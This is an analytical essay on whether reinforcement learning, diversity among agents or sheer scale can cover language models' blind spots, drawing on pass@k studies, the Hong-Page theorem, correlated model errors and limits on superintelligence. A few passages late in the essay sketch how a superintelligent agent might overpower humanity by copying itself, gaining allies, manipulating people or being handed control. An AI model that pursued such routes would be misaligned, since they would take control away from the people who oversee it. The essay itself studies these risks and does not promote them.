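| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
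| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, when coverage had hardly changed. The later steps added about three points of reliability on Omni-MATH but lowered coverage by more than four points. Yue and colleagues also compared six training methods. All six ended slightly above the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, and three did on the Omni-MATH test, so training does not always narrow coverage.

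The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, in at least one attempt. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. For two problems, the researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that it already tended to produce them.

Yue and colleagues trace the limit to the predispositions a model acquires from human writing, which they call a double-edged prior. The model needs these predispositions because there are so many possible texts that, starting from nothing, it would almost never stumble on a correct solution. But attempts that stray far from them are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training pulls the model back towards what it already does. This is a mild form of premise 4, that an agent's predispositions limit what it can learn from its own attempts. AlphaZero escaped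 its first predispositions, but its space of possible moves was much smaller.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer by luck, which becomes more likely with more attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a trained version when only answers counted, but when reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every number of attempts (*k*) up to 1,024.

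Lucky guesses are a serious risk on these competitions because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1,024 of about 64%, and with 8,192 attempts it would solve almost every problem.

But luck doesn't explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it answered correctly. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of the six clear cases. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. Among 51 programming problems, the trained model could no longer solve four that the base model could, and it could solve one that the base model couldn't.

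The check on reasoning has a weakness, which is that it relied on another language model. There were too many solutions to read, so Wen and colleagues had the model judge each one several times and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. The trained model's advantage was also less clear on easier problems and disappeared on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The trained model had been trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

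### Longer training

Another reply was that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA introduced ProRL, a method for running reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it expanded what a small model could solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the resulting models with thousands of attempts per problem in *The Invisible Leash?*.

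Of 3,404 problems, the second version of the ProRL model and its base model both solved 2,388 at least once, and neither solved 793. Only the base model solved another 175, and only the ProRL model solved the remaining 48, so coverage fell from about 75% to about 72% after training.

Coverage expanded on some tasks. On one type of graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On another type, it solved 96% of puzzles at the first attempt against the base model's 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% against the base model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% against 40% with 1,024.

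Wu and colleagues also report that, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 and the ProRL model solved 83.3%. Random guessing with that many attempts would do better than either, so this comparison provides little evidence about reasoning. The losses on other kinds of task are more persuasive.

### Why the hardest problems teach the least

In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain what this does to problems the model can't yet solve. Each attempt is adjusted according to its *advantage*,

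advantage = (score − group average) / spread of scores in the group

with a tiny number added to the spread to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt fails, every score is 0, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. The model learns nothing from the problem. If it has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, this happens more than 99% of the time.

Cai and colleagues first identified the problems that a model failed to solve in 256 attempts or solved only after many. In each of three rounds, they gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 such problems, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. On average across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The blind spots could be repaired, but the method used information from outside the model. Yue and colleagues had likewise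 found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every *k*.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links the loss of coverage to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on its favourite approaches, which reduces its coverage of other problems. In the paper's experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two test sets from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

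When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. They scored wrong answers as −1 instead of 0, so training could steer the model away from its failures even when no attempt in the group succeeded. They also followed individual problems through ordinary training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even as a model learns to solve new ones, and the fall comes partly from how developers direct their training effort.

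### The dispute in 2026

Models that can use tools may gain more from reinforcement learning. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, repeating the attempt won't help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required searching, then gave it 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems.

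| 100 problems of each kind | Base model | Trained on expert examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Reinforcement learning gained five problems of the last kind and lost one. That is weak evidence, since six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than one time in five. The contrast with imitation is stronger, because the model trained by reinforcement solved nine of these questions that the model trained by imitation missed, and the opposite happened only once. But neither method is reliably better for coverage, since Wu and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics, where imitation preserved or widened coverage on all six test sets and reinforcement learning narrowed it on four.

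*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent scored higher with its best of two attempts than its base model did with its best of 16. The gain is large, but 16 attempts are too few to show which problems the base model could never solve. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a partly trained model raised both the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and the share solved within 32 (pass@32). When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. For recalling facts, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models had a clear lead up to 64 attempts, but the lead shrank as the number approached 256. This suggests that training mostly made knowledge the models already had easier to recall.

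Reinforcement learning now appears able to teach a model to solve at least some problems that its base could not. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO made a model lose 6.3% of the problems its base could solve and gain 5.4% in new ones, so the main effect was to replace some solvable problems with others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview, concludes that how severe the limit is depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. Most of the evidence comes from models of up to 32 billion parameters, because larger experiments are expensive, and it may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

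### Progress from one system to the next

These experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Coverage can also grow when developers build a new system with more computing power, different data and a different design. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, show how quickly this can happen. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, people can solve all the games.

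| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

The September score used ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it can see of its earlier moves. With another harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. Most of its failures under the standard harness therefore depended on how the harness handled its memory, and don't show that the model couldn't form the right ideas. Within six months, it was clear that the March scores did not reflect a lasting blind spot of language models.

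Problems that no person has solved are a harder test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model solved two (about 3%) within a fixed budget and reportedly five (about 7%) across all attempts. Nobody knows how many of the other problems are blind spots, because some may be beyond any agent with such a budget.

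### Capability and generality

A single percentage also doesn't show which problems a system misses. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead plot an agent's success rate against the difficulty of the problems. *Capability* is the area under this curve, so it grows as the agent solves more and harder problems. *Generality* is high if the agent solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and little beyond it, and low if its successes and failures are scattered.

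For example, suppose a test has ten problems at each of four levels.

| Problems solved | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Agents A and B have the same coverage and capability, but A is far more general. B fails half of the easiest problems even though it can solve some of the hardest, as one would expect of an agent with blind spots. A may just need more time or memory. An agent can thus become more capable without becoming more general, or the reverse.

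How general an AI system seems depends on who decides what is difficult. If difficulty means how often people fail, an AI system whose strengths differ from ours will seem less general than a person who solves as many problems. Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues addressed part of this problem in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rated test questions on 18 scales for what they demand, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge, and used the results of 15 language models to build a profile of each model's abilities. Researchers can use these profiles to predict whether a model will succeed on a new question. If a model systematically fails questions that should be easy given its profile, that is a sign that the scales have missed something, possibly a blind spot.

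### Wider coverage from a fixed structure

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accepts that larger models cover more tasks, and calls scale "triumphant" in this respect. But he argues that growth produces only "broader narrow intelligence", because the system's structure stays the same. A language model with 70 billion parameters does not turn into a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) when it meets a problem that a decision tree would suit better. People also still have to choose the model's *hyperparameters*, settings such as network size and learning speed. Even using a finished model involves such choices, since someone has to write the prompt.

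Kriuk proposes measuring progress by how few of these settings people must supply for a system to perform well on varied tasks. He acknowledges that every existing system needs some.

Kriuk's observation about structure is accurate, but a fixed structure doesn't necessarily keep coverage narrow. A language model that can write and run code can build and use a decision tree without changing its own structure, much as a person can without any change to the brain. Removing the human designer wouldn't remove predispositions, since a system that chose its own settings would need some rule for choosing them. Kriuk's measure tracks how much a system depends on people, and that dependence can fall while the system's coverage stays the same.

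### Problems that nobody has written down

A benchmark contains only problems that somebody thought to write down, and usually only those whose answers a person or a program can check. *What Broke & Why* notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. Designers also tend to pick problems that current systems fail, which partly explains both the low scores at launch and the steep rise that follows.

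Repeated attempts do not reveal blind spots outside a problem set, because they search for new answers to the same questions. If a system solves all of 500 problems chosen at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about 0.6% of the problems from that source. This estimate does not apply to problems from anywhere else, such as the rings of stones that defeated the Go program KataGo.

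## Whether many agents can cover what one agent misses

Amateur Go players can learn to handle the rings of stones that defeated KataGo, so an amateur and KataGo together could handle more Go positions than either could alone. Similarly, a large population of agents with different predispositions might overcome the limits of its members. Each agent would still have blind spots, but others could solve the problems it missed.

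### Independent and shared misses

Suppose five agents each miss 10% of problems, and the group covers a problem if at least one member solves it. If their misses are independent, all five miss a problem with probability 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. But if half of each agent's misses are common to all of them, the group misses about 5% of problems, no matter how many such agents join it.

| Agents | Group misses if all misses are independent | Group misses if half are shared |
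|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00004% |

These figures assume that the group recognises a right answer when one member finds it. If five agents with independent misses instead settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote, the group is wrong whenever three or more members are wrong, which happens 0.86% of the time. That error rate is much lower than any one member's, but over 800 times higher than the 1 in 100,000 chance that all five miss.

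### Hong and Page's model

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, report that a team picked at random from a varied population can beat a team of that population's best performers. In the simulation, agents search a circle of 2,000 points for the one with the highest value. Each agent is defined by three different step sizes between 1 and 20, in a fixed order. It looks ahead by each step size in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads higher. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 such agents.

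Agents in a group take turns. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that when one agent gets stuck, another tries to improve on the point it reached, and the group stops when no member can. Hong and Page found that ten randomly chosen agents did better as a group than the ten agents with the best average results.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) reran the simulation and listed the agents, which makes it easier to see why the random group did better. Her ten best agents had only ten different step sizes between them, and three of the agents used 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. One of her random groups had 19 of the 20 possible step sizes. A group gets stuck at any point that is higher than every point its steps can reach. If the values are random, the best group would get stuck at about one point in 11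 and the random group at about one in 20.

The result depends on the landscape. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when the landscape is rugged enough and agents have many search methods to choose from. In other simulations, where neighbouring points had similar values, groups of the best performers did better.

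### The theorem and Thompson's criticism

Hong and Page also proved a theorem about groups of this kind. It assumes a single best point and a finite set of agents that meet these conditions:

- An agent never moves to a worse point, and running the same agent again changes nothing.
- Every agent fails to reach the best point from at least one starting point.
- At every point except the best, at least one agent moves on.
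- One agent has a better average result than all the others.

Under the theorem's conditions, for some group size, a randomly drawn group will outperform a group of the same number of agents chosen as the best from a larger random draw.

Thompson explains the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six agents. Throwing it fifty times gives a group of fifty that almost certainly includes all six agents. Throwing it ten thousand times gives so many copies of the best agent that the best fifty are all copies of it. A group with all six agents always finds the best point, because at any other point at least one of them can find a better one. The fifty copies sometimes fail, because together they do no better than a single copy.

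She found that the theorem is false as stated. If two points have equal values, agents can move between them without improving, so the group may stay stuck. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but she thinks the repaired version does little more than restate its assumptions. She adds that it has no bearing on hiring, since an employer can't hire fifty workers from six applicants.

The third condition matters most for blind spots. Once ties are ruled out, it amounts to assuming that no point leaves every agent stuck, which a sceptic about collectives would deny. Even the simulation violates this condition. Thompson points out that all 6,840 agents get stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest lies within the next 20 steps, which happens on about 1% of random landscapes.

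Thompson also denies that diversity explains the simulation's result. Hong and Page rated the difference between two agents from 0 to 3 by counting the positions in which their lists of steps differ. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible rating, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which often improves algorithms.

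Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds considerable value in her discussion of randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. The rating is a poor measure of diversity. For example, the ten agents (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2) get the highest possible rating because no two of them match in any position, but together they use only ten different step sizes, the same number as Thompson's ten best agents.

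*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to political uses of the theorem. Hong and Page's models still show how agents that get stuck in different places can help each other, but how often real agents do so has to be measured.

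### A World of Views

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) expect intelligence to grow through a network of people, machines and organisations, each with its own worldview. They write that "every worldview is selective", because it treats some facts and qualities as real or important and ignores others. They want worldviews to be modular, so that an agent can replace one set of ideas without giving up the rest, and open, so that it can deal with agents who see things differently. Agents would form temporary coalitions, much as people do in open-source software projects, instead of a fixed hierarchy.

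Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that any fixed goal gives an agent a partial perspective. A universal goal would not help, since whatever an agent did to achieve part of it would work against another part. They also object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out an earlier step, identifying the problems worth solving.

A varied population could help most with blind spots that an agent doesn't know it has. The agent can't set out to repair them, but another agent may run into the problem and mention it. However, Veitas and Weinbaum describe a vision of society and don't estimate how much more such a network would cover. They assume that abundance will free agents from competing to survive, and they leave cooperation optional. Their two requirements may also work against diversity, because agents that freely exchange ideas may end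 up with the same ones.

### Errors that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models from different companies make up a varied population. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For questions that two models both got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

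| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and design. If this pattern continues, a group of models will gain less from its variety as the models improve.

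Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably agree on many of them too. The measure also leaves out how often two models miss the same question. But agreement on wrong answers matters for voting, because models that give the same wrong answer can outvote those that give the correct one.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers each chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models is justified, since some applicants suit the job better than others, but the result shows that consulting more models may add little.

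*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the correlation almost unchanged. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Suppose all forecasters are equally accurate and none leans consistently high or low. Averaging three forecasts reduces the mean squared error by 53% if the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.2, but by only 15% if it is 0.77. Adding more forecasters can never reduce the error by more than 80% in the first case or 23% in the second.

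Some of this correlation would exist even without blind spots, because when an event with a 10% chance happens, every well-informed forecaster has the same large error. The human range also comes from earlier research, in which people were not answering the same 568 questions.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Different models may all offer the same few ideas in response to open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of more than 70 language models to each of 100 real requests. The researchers converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto for a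 social media page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may lack real diversity if its members had similar training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are less alarming than they look. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. They now describe this as a guide to the scale, not a matched comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. The original pairs were two to three times as likely to be that similar, so some of the sameness is real.

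The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90% compared time to a river. The responses also contained 143 other comparisons, most of them rare. Nobody has collected a reliable set of human responses to compare with these, and people have likened time to a river since antiquity. The result is also only indirect evidence about blind spots, because a model that gives an unoriginal metaphor hasn't failed to solve a problem. But it suggests that a few attempts by many models could miss ideas that the same models would produce if asked hundreds of times.

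### A group is also an agent

An organisation, or a network of programs that answers questions together, is itself an agent. Its rules for sharing information and choosing answers are predispositions, and they can create blind spots that its members don't have. Suppose four copies of KataGo and an amateur who knows about the rings play as a team and choose each move by majority vote. The amateur sees the danger, but the four copies outvote the amateur and the team loses. A team with the same members could win if it let the amateur decide in such positions.

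A group's performance also depends on who communicates with whom. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated agents that solved problems while communicating with their neighbours. Groups did best when neighbours had different abilities. But in the long run, they did better when neighbours had similar knowledge, because this preserved differences across the whole network. An organisation that connects everyone to everyone else may therefore lose some of the variety it needs.

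*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* observes that people often blame institutions' blind spots on incentives, and blame the blind spots of people working with computers on misunderstandings between the person and the computer. It suggests that both explanations may be symptoms of a wider problem, that generalising intelligence is very hard. Either way, an institution that punishes people for reporting what it misses will not cover its blind spots just by recruiting more members.

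Better rules for combining answers can help. A comment on the essay mentions the *weighted majority algorithm*, which combines predictors that learn after each question whether they were right. All members start with equal weight, and the group gives the answer with the most total weight. Each member that was wrong then loses half its weight, so a member that is nearly always right will soon outweigh the rest. On yes-or-no questions, the group errs only when at least half of the total weight supports the wrong answer, so each group error reduces the total by at least a quarter. A group of five can therefore make 100 errors only if every member has made at least 40.

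No such rule removes every blind spot. If a computer can run all the members and the rules that combine them, the whole group is one program, and the diagonal argument applies to it however many members join. Diversity can still shrink blind spots greatly, as in the example of the five independent agents.

### Whether one system could hold the same diversity

A single system can contain many agents by running their programs in turn. For example, one computer can run five different programs and compare their answers. It covers the same problems as the five would separately and needs about as much computation.

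Merging the five into one mind may be harder. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes hypothetical agents with separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, whose power is the product of the three. Agents with scores of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) each have a power of 2,500. If combining them in one brain gives only (21, 21, 5), its power is 2,205, less than either had alone. These numbers are invented, and when Goldblum and colleagues tested blended image classifiers, they came close to the better network on all three tasks. But those networks did the same kind of work. According to the essay's discussion, it is less clear how to connect, say, a program for social interaction with one that predicts the stock market.

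Rewording the prompt might also get more variety from one trained network. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings, one of which told the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. The rewordings made the responses measurably more varied. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rewording a prompt can therefore make a model repeat its most common idea less often, but this experiment doesn't show that it leads the model to produce new ideas.

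Separate agents have a further advantage when a mistake is irreversible. In the earlier example of two doors, one good and one bad, a single agent has to choose one, however many possibilities it has considered. Two agents can take one door each, and later agents can learn from what happened to them. A single system could do this only if it had several bodies and was willing to lose one.

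## Whether incomplete coverage puts a ceiling on capability

Agents can keep improving while always missing some problems, as in the endless series of agents that solve only even-numbered problems. But that series shows only that such improvement is logically possible. In practice, gains in one ability might require too great a loss in others, or there might be few problems on which greater intelligence helps. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued for the first possibility, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel mainly for the second.

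### Many dimensions and no ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) thinks intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately. He rejects the common picture of a ladder with mice low down, humans higher up and future machines above them. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, and a calculator does arithmetic better than anyone, but neither is smarter than a person overall. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

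Kelly also applies the engineering rule that no design can be best in every respect. A mind that does everything will therefore lose to specialists at each task. He expects AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". Machines as a class can already run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

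Because minds differ along many dimensions, some can't be ranked against each other, but others can. A modern phone beats a 1980s desktop computer on speed, memory, storage, weight and power consumption, although the designers of both had to make trade-offs. Kelly's rule applies to designs that use the same resources and technology. It is also about how a generalist compares with specialists, and an AI system could lose to a specialised program at each task and still beat every human at all of them.

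Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a limit, because every physical quantity we know of is finite. He asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at that limit. The premise is doubtful, since physicists don't know whether space is finite. Even if the premise is true, the limit could be far above the human level.

The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* answers Kelly's question by pointing to biological constraints on human intelligence that don't apply to computers. Human heads have to fit through the birth canal, and brains use a lot of energy. Neurons in the cortex can't get much smaller before random misfiring becomes a serious problem. Evolution also selected people for having children and getting along in groups, which takes different skills from large-scale engineering.

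The post adds that human mental abilities tend to be positively correlated, which would be unexpected if each came at the expense of the others. Some savants have an extraordinary skill and few apparent deficits. An AI system might also switch between ways of thinking to suit the task, so any trade-off would last only for that task.

This is good evidence that humans are not at the limit, but weaker evidence about where the limit is, because abilities could rise together among people and still conflict in a much more capable mind. According to the post, nobody knows where the trade-offs for AI lie, and Kelly is right that no agent could solve every conceivable problem and that growth may not be exponential. But an AI system could be dangerous if it led only in the skills needed to predict and change the world, and even steady growth could become too fast for people to follow.

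### Problems without shortcuts

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Hoel imagines a mind 100 times smarter than people at every kind of problem they work on. He still wouldn't worry, because he argues that many of these problems have no solution much more efficient than the ones people already have. Small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems, useful data are often scarce, and some problems take a huge amount of computation whatever the method. The last point relies on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but no quick general method for finding them. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

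He illustrates the point with games. If a superintelligence plays chess with only its king and pawns, an ordinary player with a full set will beat it. He thinks a 30-second head start in the real-time strategy game StarCraft would probably let great human players win consistently. He imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat all of humanity, and asks how it could win if it can't even predict next week's weather.

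The chess example shows that intelligence can't rescue a lost position, but it doesn't show that intelligence has a limit. Outside a game, handicaps can also change, because an agent that starts with very little might earn money, copy itself or find allies. One reader of Hoel's essay commented that people may hand over control voluntarily, by leaving more and more decisions to AI.

Another reader replied that a plan can work whatever the weather does, and that small nudges can control an unpredictable system. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without a forecast. Hoel's examples are a good reason to doubt that intelligence always wins, but they do not show that an agent must win from every starting point to become far more capable than people.

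### Limits of the agent and limits of the problem

Any player would lose from the lost chess position, so the limit there lies in the problem. A blind spot is a limit of the agent, because another agent with the same resources could do better. Both kinds of limit can hold capability back, but only limits of the agent support the argument from blind spots.

Reversing a secure hash function is an extreme example of a problem that almost no agent can solve. A hash function turns a string of data into a short fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint is quick, but if the function is secure, there is no practical way to recover a random string from its fingerprint except by guessing. Suppose someone chooses 256 random bits, publishes their fingerprint and stores the bits in a tiny program. The program can output the original string immediately, while an agent that had to guess it, at a billion billion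 guesses per second, would need about 10^51 years.

No agent is perfectly general, since a trivial program can solve a problem that a superintelligence couldn't. But this doesn't rule out an agent far more capable than people. Chimpanzees and humans are equally unable to reverse a secure hash, yet only humans have sent probes to other planets. The trivial program also succeeds only because it has data that the other agents lack, so their failure isn't really a blind spot.

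A strict limit can also leave plenty of room for improvement. In a comment on *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reader with a background in statistics mentions the limit on sorting. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Comparing every item with every other takes about 500 billion. No intelligence can beat the limit, but a method that comes close to it is about 27,000 times as fast as comparing every pair.

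Chaotic systems leave much less room for improvement, because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error 1/32 the size that would make it useless, and the error doubles every two days. The forecast is then useful for ten days. Halving the initial error adds only two days, and making the measurements 1,000 times as precise adds about 20.

AI Impacts wrote in 2023 that weather simulations become worse than guesses based on past climate after about ten days. Better measurements can extend this period, but quantum physics rules out perfect measurements. A superintelligence could still find patterns that people have missed. Some chaotic systems have averages that can be predicted reliably even when individual events can't, though in others the averages also change unpredictably.

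People may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts reports that individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and thinks this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. That would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. But it is not known how far chaos affects the brain as a whole, and fraudsters manipulate people without predicting their behaviour in detail.

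The need to run experiments is another limit. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that processes in cells can't be sped up. A better thinker can still choose experiments more wisely and learn more from each, so this limit affects how fast progress happens more than how far it eventually goes.

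### Why a plateau at the human level is unlikely

In their report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence. The table gives an example of each limit and something a more capable agent could still do.

| Limit | Example | What an agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | no signal travels faster than light | build computers closer to the limit |
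| Real time | living things take time to grow | choose better experiments and run many at once |
| Handling matter | building a factory takes time and energy | find designs that are easier to build |
| Ignorance | no instrument is perfectly precise | build better instruments |
| Computational hardness | perfect chess requires an impossibly large search | play very well by approximate methods |
| Logic | no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop | answer correctly for many programs |

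These limits apply to all agents, so they are not blind spots. Logic is a partial exception because one program may give the right answer in a particular case where another fails, even though no program can solve the whole problem in the last row.

Some of the limits are extremely high. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough for about 7 billion trillion erasures per second at that minimum. Its roughly 100 trillion synapses each pass on only a few signals per second on average. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that this limit is far above the human level.

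Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power to determine the level it eventually reaches. They call a system superintelligent only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. They add that even such a system would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, and they decline to predict whether it could cure ageing or restore the climate.

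Theorems about hard problems help little with such predictions. No computer will ever search the whole game tree of chess, but programs can beat every human without doing so. A useful negative result would have to show that a problem has no good approximate solution either, and Genewein and colleagues say that theorists know much less about this. For some problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it.

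They accept part of premise 4, that greater capability does not remove blind spots. A strong predisposition makes learning more efficient, but it usually lowers the best performance a system can reach across a broad range of tasks, and extra computing power can't raise that limit. Further progress then requires a new design. This puts a ceiling on a single design, but not on a series of designs, each with different predispositions from the last.

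Even if individual systems plateaued at the human level, developers could run more of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold per year. In their estimate, hardware performance for its price grows about 1.5 times, spending 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency three times, which multiplies to 11.25. If this continued, developers could soon run millions of human-level systems. But copies of one system share its blind spots, so they would add speed more reliably than coverage. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical systems can gain by working together.

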